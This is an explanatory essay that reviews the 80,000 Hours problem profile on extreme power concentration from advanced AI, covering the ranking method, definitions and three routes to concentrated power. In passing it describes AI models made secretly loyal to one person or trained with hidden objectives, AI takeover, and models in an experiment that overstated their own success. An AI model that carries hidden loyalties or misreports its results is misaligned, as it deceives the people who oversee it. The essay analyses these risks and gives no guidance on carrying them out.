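# The 80,000 Hours problem profile on extreme power concentration from advanced AI

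## What the profile is, how it was written and what it counts as extreme power concentration

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* is an article about the possibility that advanced AI will leave a very small group of people making all the important decisions about the future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, is a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI could change society. 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published the current version in 2025. It ranks extreme power concentration second on its list of the world's most pressing problems, after AI systems that seek power for themselves.

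The article is one of the organisation's problem profiles, each of which assesses a world problem as a possible focus for a reader's career. A reader therefore needs to know how much one more person could achieve, which depends on more than how bad the problem is. Climate change could do enormous damage, for example, but so many people already work on it that a newcomer might achieve more on an obscure problem.

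### How 80,000 Hours compares problems

The organisation compares problems by three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem they would solve if they doubled the resources going into it. Neglectedness is how few resources go into it now. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, staff turn the factors into quantities that multiply:

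good done ÷ extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The brackets stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and their inner terms cancel. One more person adds 2% to the effort on a problem that fifty people work on, but only 0.02% if five thousand do. If scale and solvability are equal, the person who joins the smaller field does a hundred times as much good.

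That arithmetic assumes diminishing returns, where people take the best opportunities first and leave less valuable ones for those who join later. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours allows that returns may instead rise while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue, and the field Hadshar describes is that small. The framework also includes a scoring system in which two points represent a tenfold difference, but Hadshar rates the three factors only in words, so a reader cannot recompute the problem's rank from the profile.

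In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to focus on helping people manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had ranked risks from AI first since 2016. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025) announced the change on 20 March, though the organisation now refers to it as an April decision. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, saw little work being done on its risks, and wanted to act before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms.

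80,000 Hours kept its older pages on other problems online but stopped actively investigating anything unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns readers that its views on those problems are unlikely to stay current. The positions of power concentration and climate change on its list are therefore based on research from different periods.

### From power grabs to power concentration

The profile began in April 2025 as a much shorter 80,000 Hours article, *AI-enabled power grabs*. It covered three dangers: an AI developer could seize control of a society, a military leader could stage a coup with AI-controlled weapons, and a political leader could use AI to subdue opponents and stay in office. It also introduced secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its stated purpose but is disposed to serve one person or group. In a note, the organisation credits most of the content to *AI-Enabled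 Coups*, a research paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar.

Two months later 80,000 Hours revised its problem list and put power grabs near the top. The new entry replaced one on "risks of stable totalitarianism", the danger of a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely, which had been listed among its emerging challenges. The organisation explained in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* that staff wanted to focus on the scenarios they thought most likely to be severe and urgent. They also worried that small groups could gain dangerous amounts of control without establishing totalitarianism in the traditional sense. The older article remains online, and Hadshar links to it.

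Hadshar then rewrote the profile at several times the length and under its present title. The recording of Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) dates the update to December 2025, but 80,000 Hours lists it under October in its archive. Hadshar gave two reasons for the new title when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her for the organisation's podcast on 18 December. She had first written a profile on AI-enabled coups, then noticed that she also cared about other routes to concentrated power. The second reason was political. She said that coups were a "more spicy" framing, and that people were less likely to fight about a duller title.

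Only the first of those reasons concerns the substance. Hadshar still covers coups under the milder title. Deliberate seizures of power are one of her three routes, along with concentrated wealth and the erosion of people's ability to understand events.

The order of events affects how much weight to give the ranking. The organisation moved power grabs near the top in June, when its own published case was one short article and the paper behind it. The broader problem then kept a high place when Hadshar's longer argument appeared in December. Staff had not fully updated the list page by March 2026, when its summary was still about people using AI to seize and hold power. That is closer to the April subject of power grabs than to the broader problem.

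80,000 Hours ranked extreme power concentration second among its core problems in July 2026, behind AI systems that seek power. Engineered pandemics came third, followed by conflict between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change. A reprint of the list from January, Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), also has power concentration second. 80,000 Hours does not defend the exact order and is "pretty sure" that it is wrong in some ways. Staff recommend the problem as one of the highest priority, but they label the profile "exploratory" in depth, as they did the short article before it.

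The people who supply the evidence, write the profile and inform the ranking overlap a good deal. Hadshar co-wrote the paper behind the first version, and the paper's lead author, Davidson, is her colleague at Forethought. 80,000 Hours names Forethought and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving among its sources of research and advice for the ranking. Coefficient Giving also created the original comparison framework, and 80,000 Hours discloses in a note to *Gradual disempowerment* that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Forethought runs the form for readers who want to work on power concentration.

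None of this is secret, and it would be hard to avoid in so small a field. Hadshar also took comments from people who see the subject differently, including Nora Ammann, a co-author of the main paper on gradual disempowerment. Still, the coup paper, the profile and the high rank are not three independent judgements. In her announcement, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls the profile a "waymarker" and warns readers against taking it as a consensus view.

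### What counts as extreme

Hadshar starts with how concentrated power already is. Over 800 million people live on less than three dollars a day, the world's three richest men hold around a trillion dollars, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. She considers this a problem but does not call it extreme. Power is still widely spread. According to the profile, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy accounts for no more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has sales equal to about 0.6% of world output.

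Extreme power concentration is a situation in which a small number of people have the power to make all the important decisions about the future. The word "all" makes this definition strict, but Hadshar doesn't specify how many people count as a "small number" or which decisions are "important". In the interview, she gave as examples which AI systems people build, how they deploy them and who gets the benefits. Her announcement uses a weaker wording, in which a small group gains "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". Many outcomes would fit that wording even if the group didn't make all the important decisions.

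A coup in a single country would not necessarily count as extreme power concentration. Hadshar points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government in the world. A successful coup could still be a step towards extreme concentration, or the last step if few people already held most of the power. A good deal depends on the country, since whoever seized the United States or China might use that power to dominate the world if the country also led in AI.

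It is less clear how small the group must be. Qureshi asked about a world in which several AI companies stay roughly level and their executives make the decisions together. Hadshar accepted this as a form of the problem, and added that the group could also be government officials or the central committee of an international AI project. A ruling class of hundreds or thousands might not count. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some people in the field worry mostly about one ruler or a few, while others also worry about groups this large, and she does not settle the question. If the main danger is a single dictator, though, deliberate seizure of power becomes the most important route, because one person would struggle to end up in charge any other way.

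A country can hold elections and still have extreme power concentration. In a scenario written for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States where people still vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so every candidate suits those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes. She compares this with Russia, which holds elections but is not governed democratically. She judges concentration by who makes the decisions, even if democratic institutions formally remain. Under this definition, a benevolent elite that kept everyone rich would still hold extreme power.

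A ruler who keeps every formal power but leaves the decisions to AI systems is the hardest case to classify. Hadshar limits the profile to power held by humans but concedes that many scenarios will mix human and AI power. Her text supports two tests, which can give different results. Her introduction ties power to choosing the goals that AI systems pursue. By that test the ruler is still in charge, and a dictator's control could even continue after death, since a government of AI systems might preserve the dictator's values permanently. Her definition, however, requires people who have the power to decide. A ruler who no longer understood the systems, or could not overrule them without ruin, would have lost that power, and the case would look more like gradual disempowerment.

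### The border with AI takeover and gradual disempowerment

80,000 Hours has separate profiles on both of those neighbouring problems. In an AI takeover, AI systems with their own goals seize power from humans. *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi and 80000_Hours, 2025) introduced the current article on that danger, which replaced a broader one from 2022.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without AI systems plotting. The idea comes from a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which 80,000 Hours summarises. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. A firm that hands decisions to AI does better than its rivals, so the rivals copy it. In time, a company's share price falls when its board goes against the advice of its AI systems, and officials no longer understand the systems that run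 public services well enough to change them. Institutions rely on people less and less, and may stop serving them.

Gradual disempowerment overlaps heavily with extreme power concentration, because the same process could strip most people of influence and leave a few with nearly all of it. But gradual disempowerment can end with every human powerless, whereas extreme power concentration, as Hadshar defines it, always leaves some humans in control. Her definition also includes sudden, deliberate seizures of power. And people can lose power without it becoming concentrated, if it passes to a large and varied population of AI systems.

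Researchers who work on gradual disempowerment have told Hadshar that the line between human and AI power is arbitrary. She records two such objections in *New 80k problem profile*. The first is that most takeovers will involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so the difference will look blurry at the time. The second is that even if it becomes clear who has won, most of the value of the future is lost either way. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she largely agreed. She draws the line for "analytical simplicity", to separate out a smaller part of the subject, and does not think it marks a deep difference. The notes to the profile give two more reasons for the line: some of the dynamics are specific to human actors, and the organisation already had articles on AI systems gaining power.

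That is a reasonable way to divide up articles but a weaker basis for ranking them. In its comparison framework, 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. If takeover by humans and takeover by AI systems share many causes and remedies, their separate places at the top of the list depend partly on how the organisation chose to divide them.

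Hadshar's own example of a practical difference depends on a different distinction, between deliberate seizures of power and institutional drift. Extreme power concentration can come about in both ways. She thinks alignment audits, which examine AI models for hidden or unwanted goals, would help greatly against a coup by secretly loyal military systems but do little against gradual disempowerment. The same audits also help against AI takeover, as the 80,000 Hours profile notes, because they make it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

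## How AI could put political power in few hands

Anyone who wants to do something large today needs many people's help. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Those people can refuse, strike or resign, which limits what employers and rulers can do. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar argues that AI could remove this limit and allow the few people who control the best AI systems to gain political power over everyone else.

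### Work without workers

Hadshar's first premise is that automation concentrates the ability to get things done. If AI systems work more cheaply than people, wages fall and more income goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, factories and data centres. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and she thinks a similar share could eventually pay for AI.

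Owners could also expand their workforce much faster. Recruiting is slow, organisations become unwieldy as they grow, and people refuse some kinds of work. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has money and computing power. A small group could therefore carry out a project that most people would find abhorrent without persuading anyone else to join.

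Hadshar expects large gaps in access to AI. If everyone had equally good AI, none of this would concentrate power much. Rich people can afford to run more copies of AI systems. Companies already use some models that they do not release, and they may restrict access further as models become more dangerous. One developer might also pull far ahead through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each generation builds a better one. Rivals could have their own intelligence explosions later, but they might never catch up.

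Hadshar concedes that power might stay distributed anyway. AI may never become good enough at research or persuasion to transform much. The feedback loop in AI research may be weak, so that automating the research brings only a small burst of progress. Competition could give the public access to ever better models. If people doubt that AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, they will deploy fewer of them, and someone planning a coup may fear that the AI would turn against them.

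Competition between developers would not protect workers, however, because it would make AI labour cheaper and probably push wages down sooner. A supply of tasks that people still do better than AI would protect them. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. But Hadshar argues that new jobs cannot save workers if AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, which is what the leading companies are trying to achieve. She accepts that if office work is easier to automate, manual workers might first gain bargaining power, which they could use to strengthen institutions while it lasts.

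The profile's forecasts of when this might happen are old. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance of fully automated labour by 2116. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* dates the survey to 2023. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, but the answers are 69 years apart, which is a reason to trust neither date much. AI developers now expect AGI far sooner. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, though minimal AGI is a lower bar than automating all work.

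Tests of whether AI can already do AI research give a more modest picture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human method the models had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and both overstated their success. One possible reason, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is that agents progress most on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. Owen and Bye still call progress "exceptionally fast". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

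The labour market may show an early sign of AI replacing workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a Burning Glass Institute estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. The shortfall comes from slower hiring, and AI is only a possible cause. Hadshar's argument depends on a far larger change, in which most people's labour loses its value.

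### The Apex AI scenario

Her second premise is that a small group could turn this economic advantage into political power. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional American company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029 and starts an intelligence explosion. Rivals, some Chinese, are only months behind. The US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

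By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models produced for the council predict collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the nation, because the merging companies usually built those advisers too. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other economies have stagnated. The executives could seize the council, but they already steer its decisions through the systems they control.

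The story combines Hadshar's three routes to political power. Apex has quietly captured an institution, the state depends on AI companies for money, and the public cannot see what is happening. Each route makes the others easier. Wealth buys influence, control of institutions protects wealth, and confused citizens cannot resist either. Hadshar thinks one route alone might be enough, but she worries most about combinations.

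### Seizing an institution

The most direct route is to use AI to take control of a government. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and plotters anywhere need other people to cooperate or stand aside. Military AI could make coups much easier. A head of state could insist on systems that obey the leader personally instead of the law. An AI company's chief executive could make its models secretly loyal, and each generation would build that loyalty into the next until the armed forces deployed a model that had it. A person or group far ahead in hacking could disable or take over other people's systems.

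Hadshar also considers a developer with such an overwhelming cognitive advantage that it could outwit a whole country or arm itself in secret. She admits that this sounds even more like science fiction.

Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though these were basic and easy to detect. Hadshar expects detection to improve, but auditors might not get enough access to a model, or might lack AI advanced enough to examine it.

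Qureshi objected that armed forces buy new technology slowly and that existing suppliers resist newcomers. Hadshar replied that military competition can speed up adoption, as it did for the Manhattan Project. She also found the slowness worrying, because she guessed that forces with little practice in vetting AI might hold back for years and then, under pressure, deploy it in a rush.

Her better reply is that a coup would not require a fully automated army. In 1967, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Small forces can succeed if the rest of the army believes they have already won, so a few automated units might be enough for plotters who also controlled the news. But Dahomey was a young and unstable state, so the example is weaker evidence about countries with strong institutions.

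Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are to the problem. Davidson also takes wealth and public understanding seriously, but Hadshar gives them more weight. She suspects that a power grab will often come at the end of a long and messy process. By then the institution worth seizing might be some new organisation of humans and AI systems, in which case plans to protect today's US government from a coup would help little.

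### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Wealth could weaken democracy without a coup. As with gradual disempowerment, the state could stop depending on its people, in this case for tax. Healthy, contented citizens work more productively and pay more tax, but that would hardly matter to a government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or diamonds often neglect or exploit their people.

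Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar offered two possible explanations. Norway may have stayed democratic because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which would be reassuring for other democracies. Or it may have stayed democratic because oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, by her rough figures, compared with 70% in the Gulf states. The second explanation is much more worrying because she expects AI to provide nearly all revenue eventually.

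The comparison between Norway and the Gulf states cannot settle the matter, because Norway has both the stronger institutions and the lower share. It is also an inexact guide to AI, because Gulf governments generally own their oil, whereas a democratic government might depend on AI companies it does not own. Power could then pass to the companies instead of the rulers.

Governments could tax the new wealth and share it out, and Hadshar expects them to do so to some extent. But rich countries now give very little to poor ones, so people in countries without AI companies might receive almost nothing. She also values the leverage that work provides, since workers can strike, while people who live on handouts depend on the state's good intentions.

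Qureshi pointed out that pensioners and unemployed people already vote, and that governments broadly represent them. Hadshar agreed that beliefs about equality matter, but most people in the world do not live in democracies, and she thinks AI could change beliefs quickly and unpredictably. Qureshi's example is also limited because today's pensioners and unemployed people live among workers who still have leverage and expect to need the same protection one day.

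### Outgrowing the world

A country or company might also grow faster than everyone else for long enough to own nearly all economic output, which Hadshar calls outgrowing the world. Suppose that one actor starts with 50% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to theirs starts at 1 and rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year. A 99% share means a ratio of 99, so the time it takes is:

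ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 20 years

The actor has 91% of world output after ten years. Everyone else still gets richer, producing about 80% more after twenty years than at the start. This assumes the gap in growth rates lasts. If the others reach 15% growth a year by copying the actor's technology, the process takes about 37 years, and if they match the actor's growth, the shares stay the same.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explains why the largest economy's lead might grow by itself. Once AI and robots do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. He models this as Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output, k is a constant and t is time. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the largest economy grows fastest and its lead keeps increasing.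 Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Hadshar lists four conditions that make outgrowing the world hard:

- **More than half of world output at the start.** Otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and form a larger, faster-growing bloc. The United States of the Apex story would be right at this threshold, since a country with a quarter of world output that triples while the rest stagnate ends up with half.
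- **A willingness to lose money in the short term.** The leader would have to give up some gains from trade, and no country can make advanced computer chips alone without a large loss of output.
- **Tight control over technology.** The leader would have to stop its own companies from selling or leaking what others could copy.
- **No fear of setting a precedent.** If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

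In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson thinks the most serious obstacle to this happening is the spread of technology. American AI companies would earn the most by working with factories abroad, so their systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the human staff who know the secrets. But a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

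This would be harder for a single company than for a country. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. It would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. He originally expected capital to double only about once a year just after AGI, but later decided that faster growth was more plausible.

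Space might offer another way to get ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. The first country or company to claim resources there could grow far larger than all the others. Neither Hadshar nor Davidson knows whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and a later arrival might build faster probes.

A reader of *New 80k problem profile* thought Hadshar had missed the most important economic argument, which comes from Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Companies stop growing partly because employees have different interests and are expensive to coordinate. If every worker were an AI system loyal to the chief executive, most of those costs would disappear and companies could become much larger. A country might put its whole economy under copies of one AGI and outcompete countries that were unwilling to do the same.

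Hadshar said that she had not considered this when writing the profile and that it was important if true. But she doubted that one system would beat a variety of specialised ones, since a uniform economy might be less inventive and all its parts could fail in the same way. She also saw the argument as a form of outgrowing the world, which would still need a big gap in AI capabilities because, if many countries had similar AI, they could all centralise and none would dominate.

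That last reply does not fully answer Wei Dai, because his argument is about willingness as well as capability. Two countries with equally good AI could still diverge if only one was willing to put everything under central control. Whoever ran that country's economy would hold enormous power at home, even if the economy never outgrew any other country's.

### Losing track of events

Hadshar's third route is what she calls epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand events and act together. She describes it as the least studied of the three. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy about AI capabilities or lobbying tailored to each member of Congress. It could also happen without any plan, if events moved too fast to follow or if AI advisers slightly favoured the companies that built them.

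People have worried about misinformation for a long time, and Qureshi cited research finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are hard to mislead. Hadshar accepted that AI might improve public understanding, since it also makes checking facts easier. She is concerned that people will increasingly learn about the world through AI systems, and that the powerful will have much better ones.

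Qureshi doubted that people would trust a chatbot's account of its own developer. Hadshar answered that people learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and that they may need AI just to keep up with the flow of information. She is also thinking of smaller groups that check power, such as journalists and judges. These points give reason to study the problem but little evidence of how large it will be. Hadshar thinks epistemic interference probably would not lead to extreme power concentration unless combined with the other routes.

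### Why opposition might fail

Almost nobody wants a handful of people to control the future. Ordinary citizens would lose their political voice, and most of today's rich and powerful people would lose out too. Hadshar treats this as a source of hope, but she gave Qureshi several reasons why opposition might fail. Events could move too quickly for institutions to respond. People might not recognise the danger in time, because secret deals between companies and officials could look like ordinary corruption. Voters might care more about war, unemployment or rights for AI systems. The winners could be rich enough to buy off potential opponents.

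She added that companies are already racing to build AGI first and that the United States openly seeks dominance in AI, even though such races may leave everyone worse off. These examples show that people can pursue power against their wider interests, but they might still unite against one group that was clearly about to win.

The speed of AI progress matters more for some routes to power than for others. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army and take over the world only after a very large intelligence explosion, and that outgrowing the rest of the world would also take quite a large one. A head of state could make military AI personally loyal to them without any explosion, even if several equally advanced companies supplied it. The intelligence curse could develop gradually, and epistemic interference may matter more in a slower world because it takes time to build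 up. Hadshar would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at today's pace, but she does not find that pace very plausible.

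## How bad, how neglected and how solvable the profile judges the problem to be

Hadshar gives no probability that power will become extremely concentrated. In the 80,000 Hours profile, she calls the chance "high enough to be very concerning" but "far from guaranteed". Her notes contain forecasts only of intermediate steps. In the survey of AI researchers she cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Neither forecast covers who would control the technology, so readers cannot combine them into a probability of extreme power concentration.

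Only the neglectedness rating contains numbers. Hadshar rates the scale as "potentially very large", partly by comparison with AI takeover. Some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also let the people controlling those systems seize power. She thinks it is too early to tell how solvable the problem is.

### What people would lose

Hadshar's case that extreme power concentration would be harmful starts from intuition. She says that handing the future to a handful of people seems clearly wrong and that most people would strongly oppose it. In the 80,000 Hours profile, she puts "a fair bit of weight" on this intuition and only some weight on more specific arguments, whose reasoning she calls "more brittle". In *New 80k problem profile*, she writes more frankly that she is moved most by common sense and a dislike of a universe with a single dominant actor, which she admits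 is "very woolly".

Intuition may be enough to show that extreme power concentration would be bad, but it can't show how bad that would be compared with a pandemic or human extinction. Ranking the problems requires that comparison, so the brittle arguments matter more than the profile suggests.

One of them is about tyranny. A democratic government needs much of the population to support its general direction, which usually stops small groups of extremists from using the state to commit mass murder. The Khmer Rouge had no such check and murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Hadshar thinks AI could put similar people in charge, because those willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, such as the sadism and lack of empathy she mentioned in her 80,000 Hours interview. She also thinks power could corrupt rulers who began with good intentions, since a ruler who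 cannot lose power can ignore other people's interests without consequence. The concern about bad traits applies mainly to power grabs. Someone who came to dominate the economy by owning the right shares need not be unusually cruel, but power could still corrupt them.

Even a benevolent ruler might leave the world much worse than it could have been. Most people would have no political power, which some philosophers consider a loss in itself. Others value political power only as protection, and would not object to a dictator who could guarantee everyone a good life forever. The future would also reflect fewer people's values. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wants different parts of the universe to do different things, and that she is frightened by proposals to work out the single best thing and spend all resources on it.

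Hadshar's last worry is that concentrated power could limit moral reflection. If the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their values permanent, their moral blind spots would have become permanent too. She marks this argument with a "maybe", because a ruler who cared about ethics might reflect more than people otherwise would, though from a narrow range of experience. Some people she cites in *New 80k problem profile* think any dictator would reflect and end up pursuing the good. Others think a lone dictator might be so idiosyncratic, or so uninterested in reflection, that most of the future's value would be lost.

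### How long it could last

The ranking depends heavily on how long the harm would last, because 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* includes a deliberately simplified calculation in which one generation per century for 100 million years makes a million future generations. A dictatorship lasting a century would then harm one of those generations, while extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Extreme power concentration can only be comparably bad to extinction if it has some chance of lasting a very long time.

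Authoritarian regimes usually end because leaders die, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* warns that a global regime built on AI could resist all of these. Hadshar similarly argues that AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's values, that citizens could not usefully strike or revolt once AI did all the economic and military work, and that a single world power would have no rivals to bring it down. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union fell partly because it was visibly losing a competition with other systems.

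Power might stay concentrated even if several major states survived. If AI systems could enforce agreements permanently, a few states might agree to divide the world's resources among themselves, or one state might use threats to make the others agree to recognise its regime. Hadshar does not know whether such commitments are technically possible.

She is also "kind of sceptical" of any claim about "forever". In the 80,000 Hours interview she said that people lack imagination about how things might change. She added that extreme power concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted only a hundred years, or ten, which is a good reason to oppose it but doesn't justify ranking it beside extinction.

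The ranking requires only a small chance that extreme power concentration would be permanent. As a rough calculation, suppose that it is as likely as extinction and would make the future half as valuable for as long as it lasted. If it lasted for 2% of the future on average, it would be 1/100 as important as extinction, and a 2% chance of permanence is enough to produce that average. Someone can therefore be very doubtful that it would last forever and still think the problem enormous, as long as they don't rule out permanence completely.

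### Whether the future might still be all right

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar considers several reasons why life under concentrated power might be tolerable, and finds them plausible but not "particularly compelling". The first is that AI could produce so much wealth that most people would live better than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. The second is that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational motive to censor or torture anyone, though they could still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Finally, the people in charge might be good, and might even have taken power reluctantly to stop others racing to build unsafe AI.

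One reader who commented on *New 80k problem profile* found a version of the first point decisive. This reader argued that people get less satisfaction from each extra thing they own, so someone who controlled whole galaxies would soon run out of selfish uses for them, and even a weak wish to help others would then decide what happened to the rest. Another reader thought that someone who controlled everything would need very little altruism to give everyone on Earth an excellent life, because welfare would by then take so few resources to provide. That reader saw an end to moral progress as the main danger.

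This is tempting because a much larger economy could provide for everyone with a small share of its output. Giving $100,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, which is about seven times what the world now produces in a year but less than 1% of the output of an economy a thousand times larger.

One reply was that most people do little for distant strangers now, and that those who do are unlikely to end up in power. Hadshar's point about how little rich countries give to poor ones supports this. According to 80,000 Hours, all countries together give less than $200 billion a year in development aid, which is under 0.2% of world output. But the reply is weaker if the economy grows enough. The same share of an economy a thousand times larger would come to as much as $25,000 a year for each person alive, or $250 if the economy grew only tenfold.

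The optimistic case therefore needs enormous growth and a ruler at least as generous as today's governments. Aid now comes from many countries, so others can still give when one does not. A single ruler might give nothing, and nobody else could make up for it. Even a generous income would not restore anyone's political voice. The first reader also relied on moral trade, in which people with different values bargain so that each gets what matters most to them. For example, people who cared about preventing suffering could pay those indifferent to it. Such bargains work only if people have something to offer, and under extreme power concentration most would not.

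Concentration might also reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and a sole world power would have no equal to fight. But the struggle to become that power could make everyone more reckless. Hadshar thinks the overall effect on other AI risks is unclear.

### How few people work on it

Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of was worth $4 million, though she wrote that more money was available privately.

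Hadshar was evidently referring to *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a grant programme from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The programme offered up to $4 million, reviewed applications in 2024 and funded 13 projects. The institute defined the subject more broadly than Hadshar does, and some of the money went to work on milder forms of concentration. The grants paid for work such as investigative journalism about AI companies' lobbying and guidance for American antitrust decisions.

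There is now more funding for this work. Longview Philanthropy accepted applications until 2 July 2026 and expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year. It also expected to fund individuals who wanted to move into the field. Longview announced no total, but two grants of $2 million a year would match the earlier programme's whole budget within a year. A Longview programme officer wrote in *New RFP on extreme power concentration* that this may be one of the world's "most important and neglected" problems.

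Newer estimates of the number of people working on the problem are no more precise than Hadshar's. 80,000 Hours puts it at "only tens", compared with about 1,000 researching alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and containing them if they don't). Even that is far fewer than the millions who work on climate change or global health.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that because of this gap, power concentration could be 1/100 as important as preventing extinction and still be "pretty competitive". The published figures don't quite support that. If "a few dozen" means 30, one more person adds 1/30 to the effort on power concentration but only 1/1,000 to the effort on alignment and control:

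(1 ÷ 30) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 33

If the two problems are equally solvable, an extra person does as much good in either field when power concentration is about 1/33 as important as alignment and control. At 1/100, that person would do only a third as much good on power concentration, which may be what Hadshar meant by "pretty competitive". The two would be equal at 1/100 if ten people worked on power concentration, or 3,000 on alignment and control. Ten might be right if only full-time workers counted, but then part-timers would also have to be left out of the thousand counted for alignment and control.

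The factor of 33 also assumes diminishing returns in which every doubling of a field solves the same share of its problem. Equal solvability then requires 30 newcomers to power concentration to solve as large a share of that problem as 1,000 newcomers would solve of alignment, which is a demanding condition. If the value of an extra person fell more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number already working on the problem, the advantage would be about 6.

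Early recruits might not have the best opportunities. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who commented on *New 80k problem profile* expected "rough going for the first 50 people", who would have to clarify the problem and work out its scope. If so, the fiftieth person to join could achieve more than the thirtieth.

It is also hard to say who belongs in the count. Governments, courts, academics and campaigners already do a great deal to limit ordinary concentrations of power. Qureshi asked why society couldn't expand that work. Hadshar answered that it helps, but that people who enforce antitrust law are unlikely to start checking AI models for secret loyalties. But some alignment researchers do develop such checks, so part of alignment research also counts as work on extreme power concentration. The figure of 30 therefore underestimates the work that bears on the problem, by an unknown amount.

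### Whether more people could solve it

Solvability depends on what doubling the effort on this problem would achieve, and doubling it would add only about 30 people. Hadshar writes in the 80,000 Hours profile that nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything.

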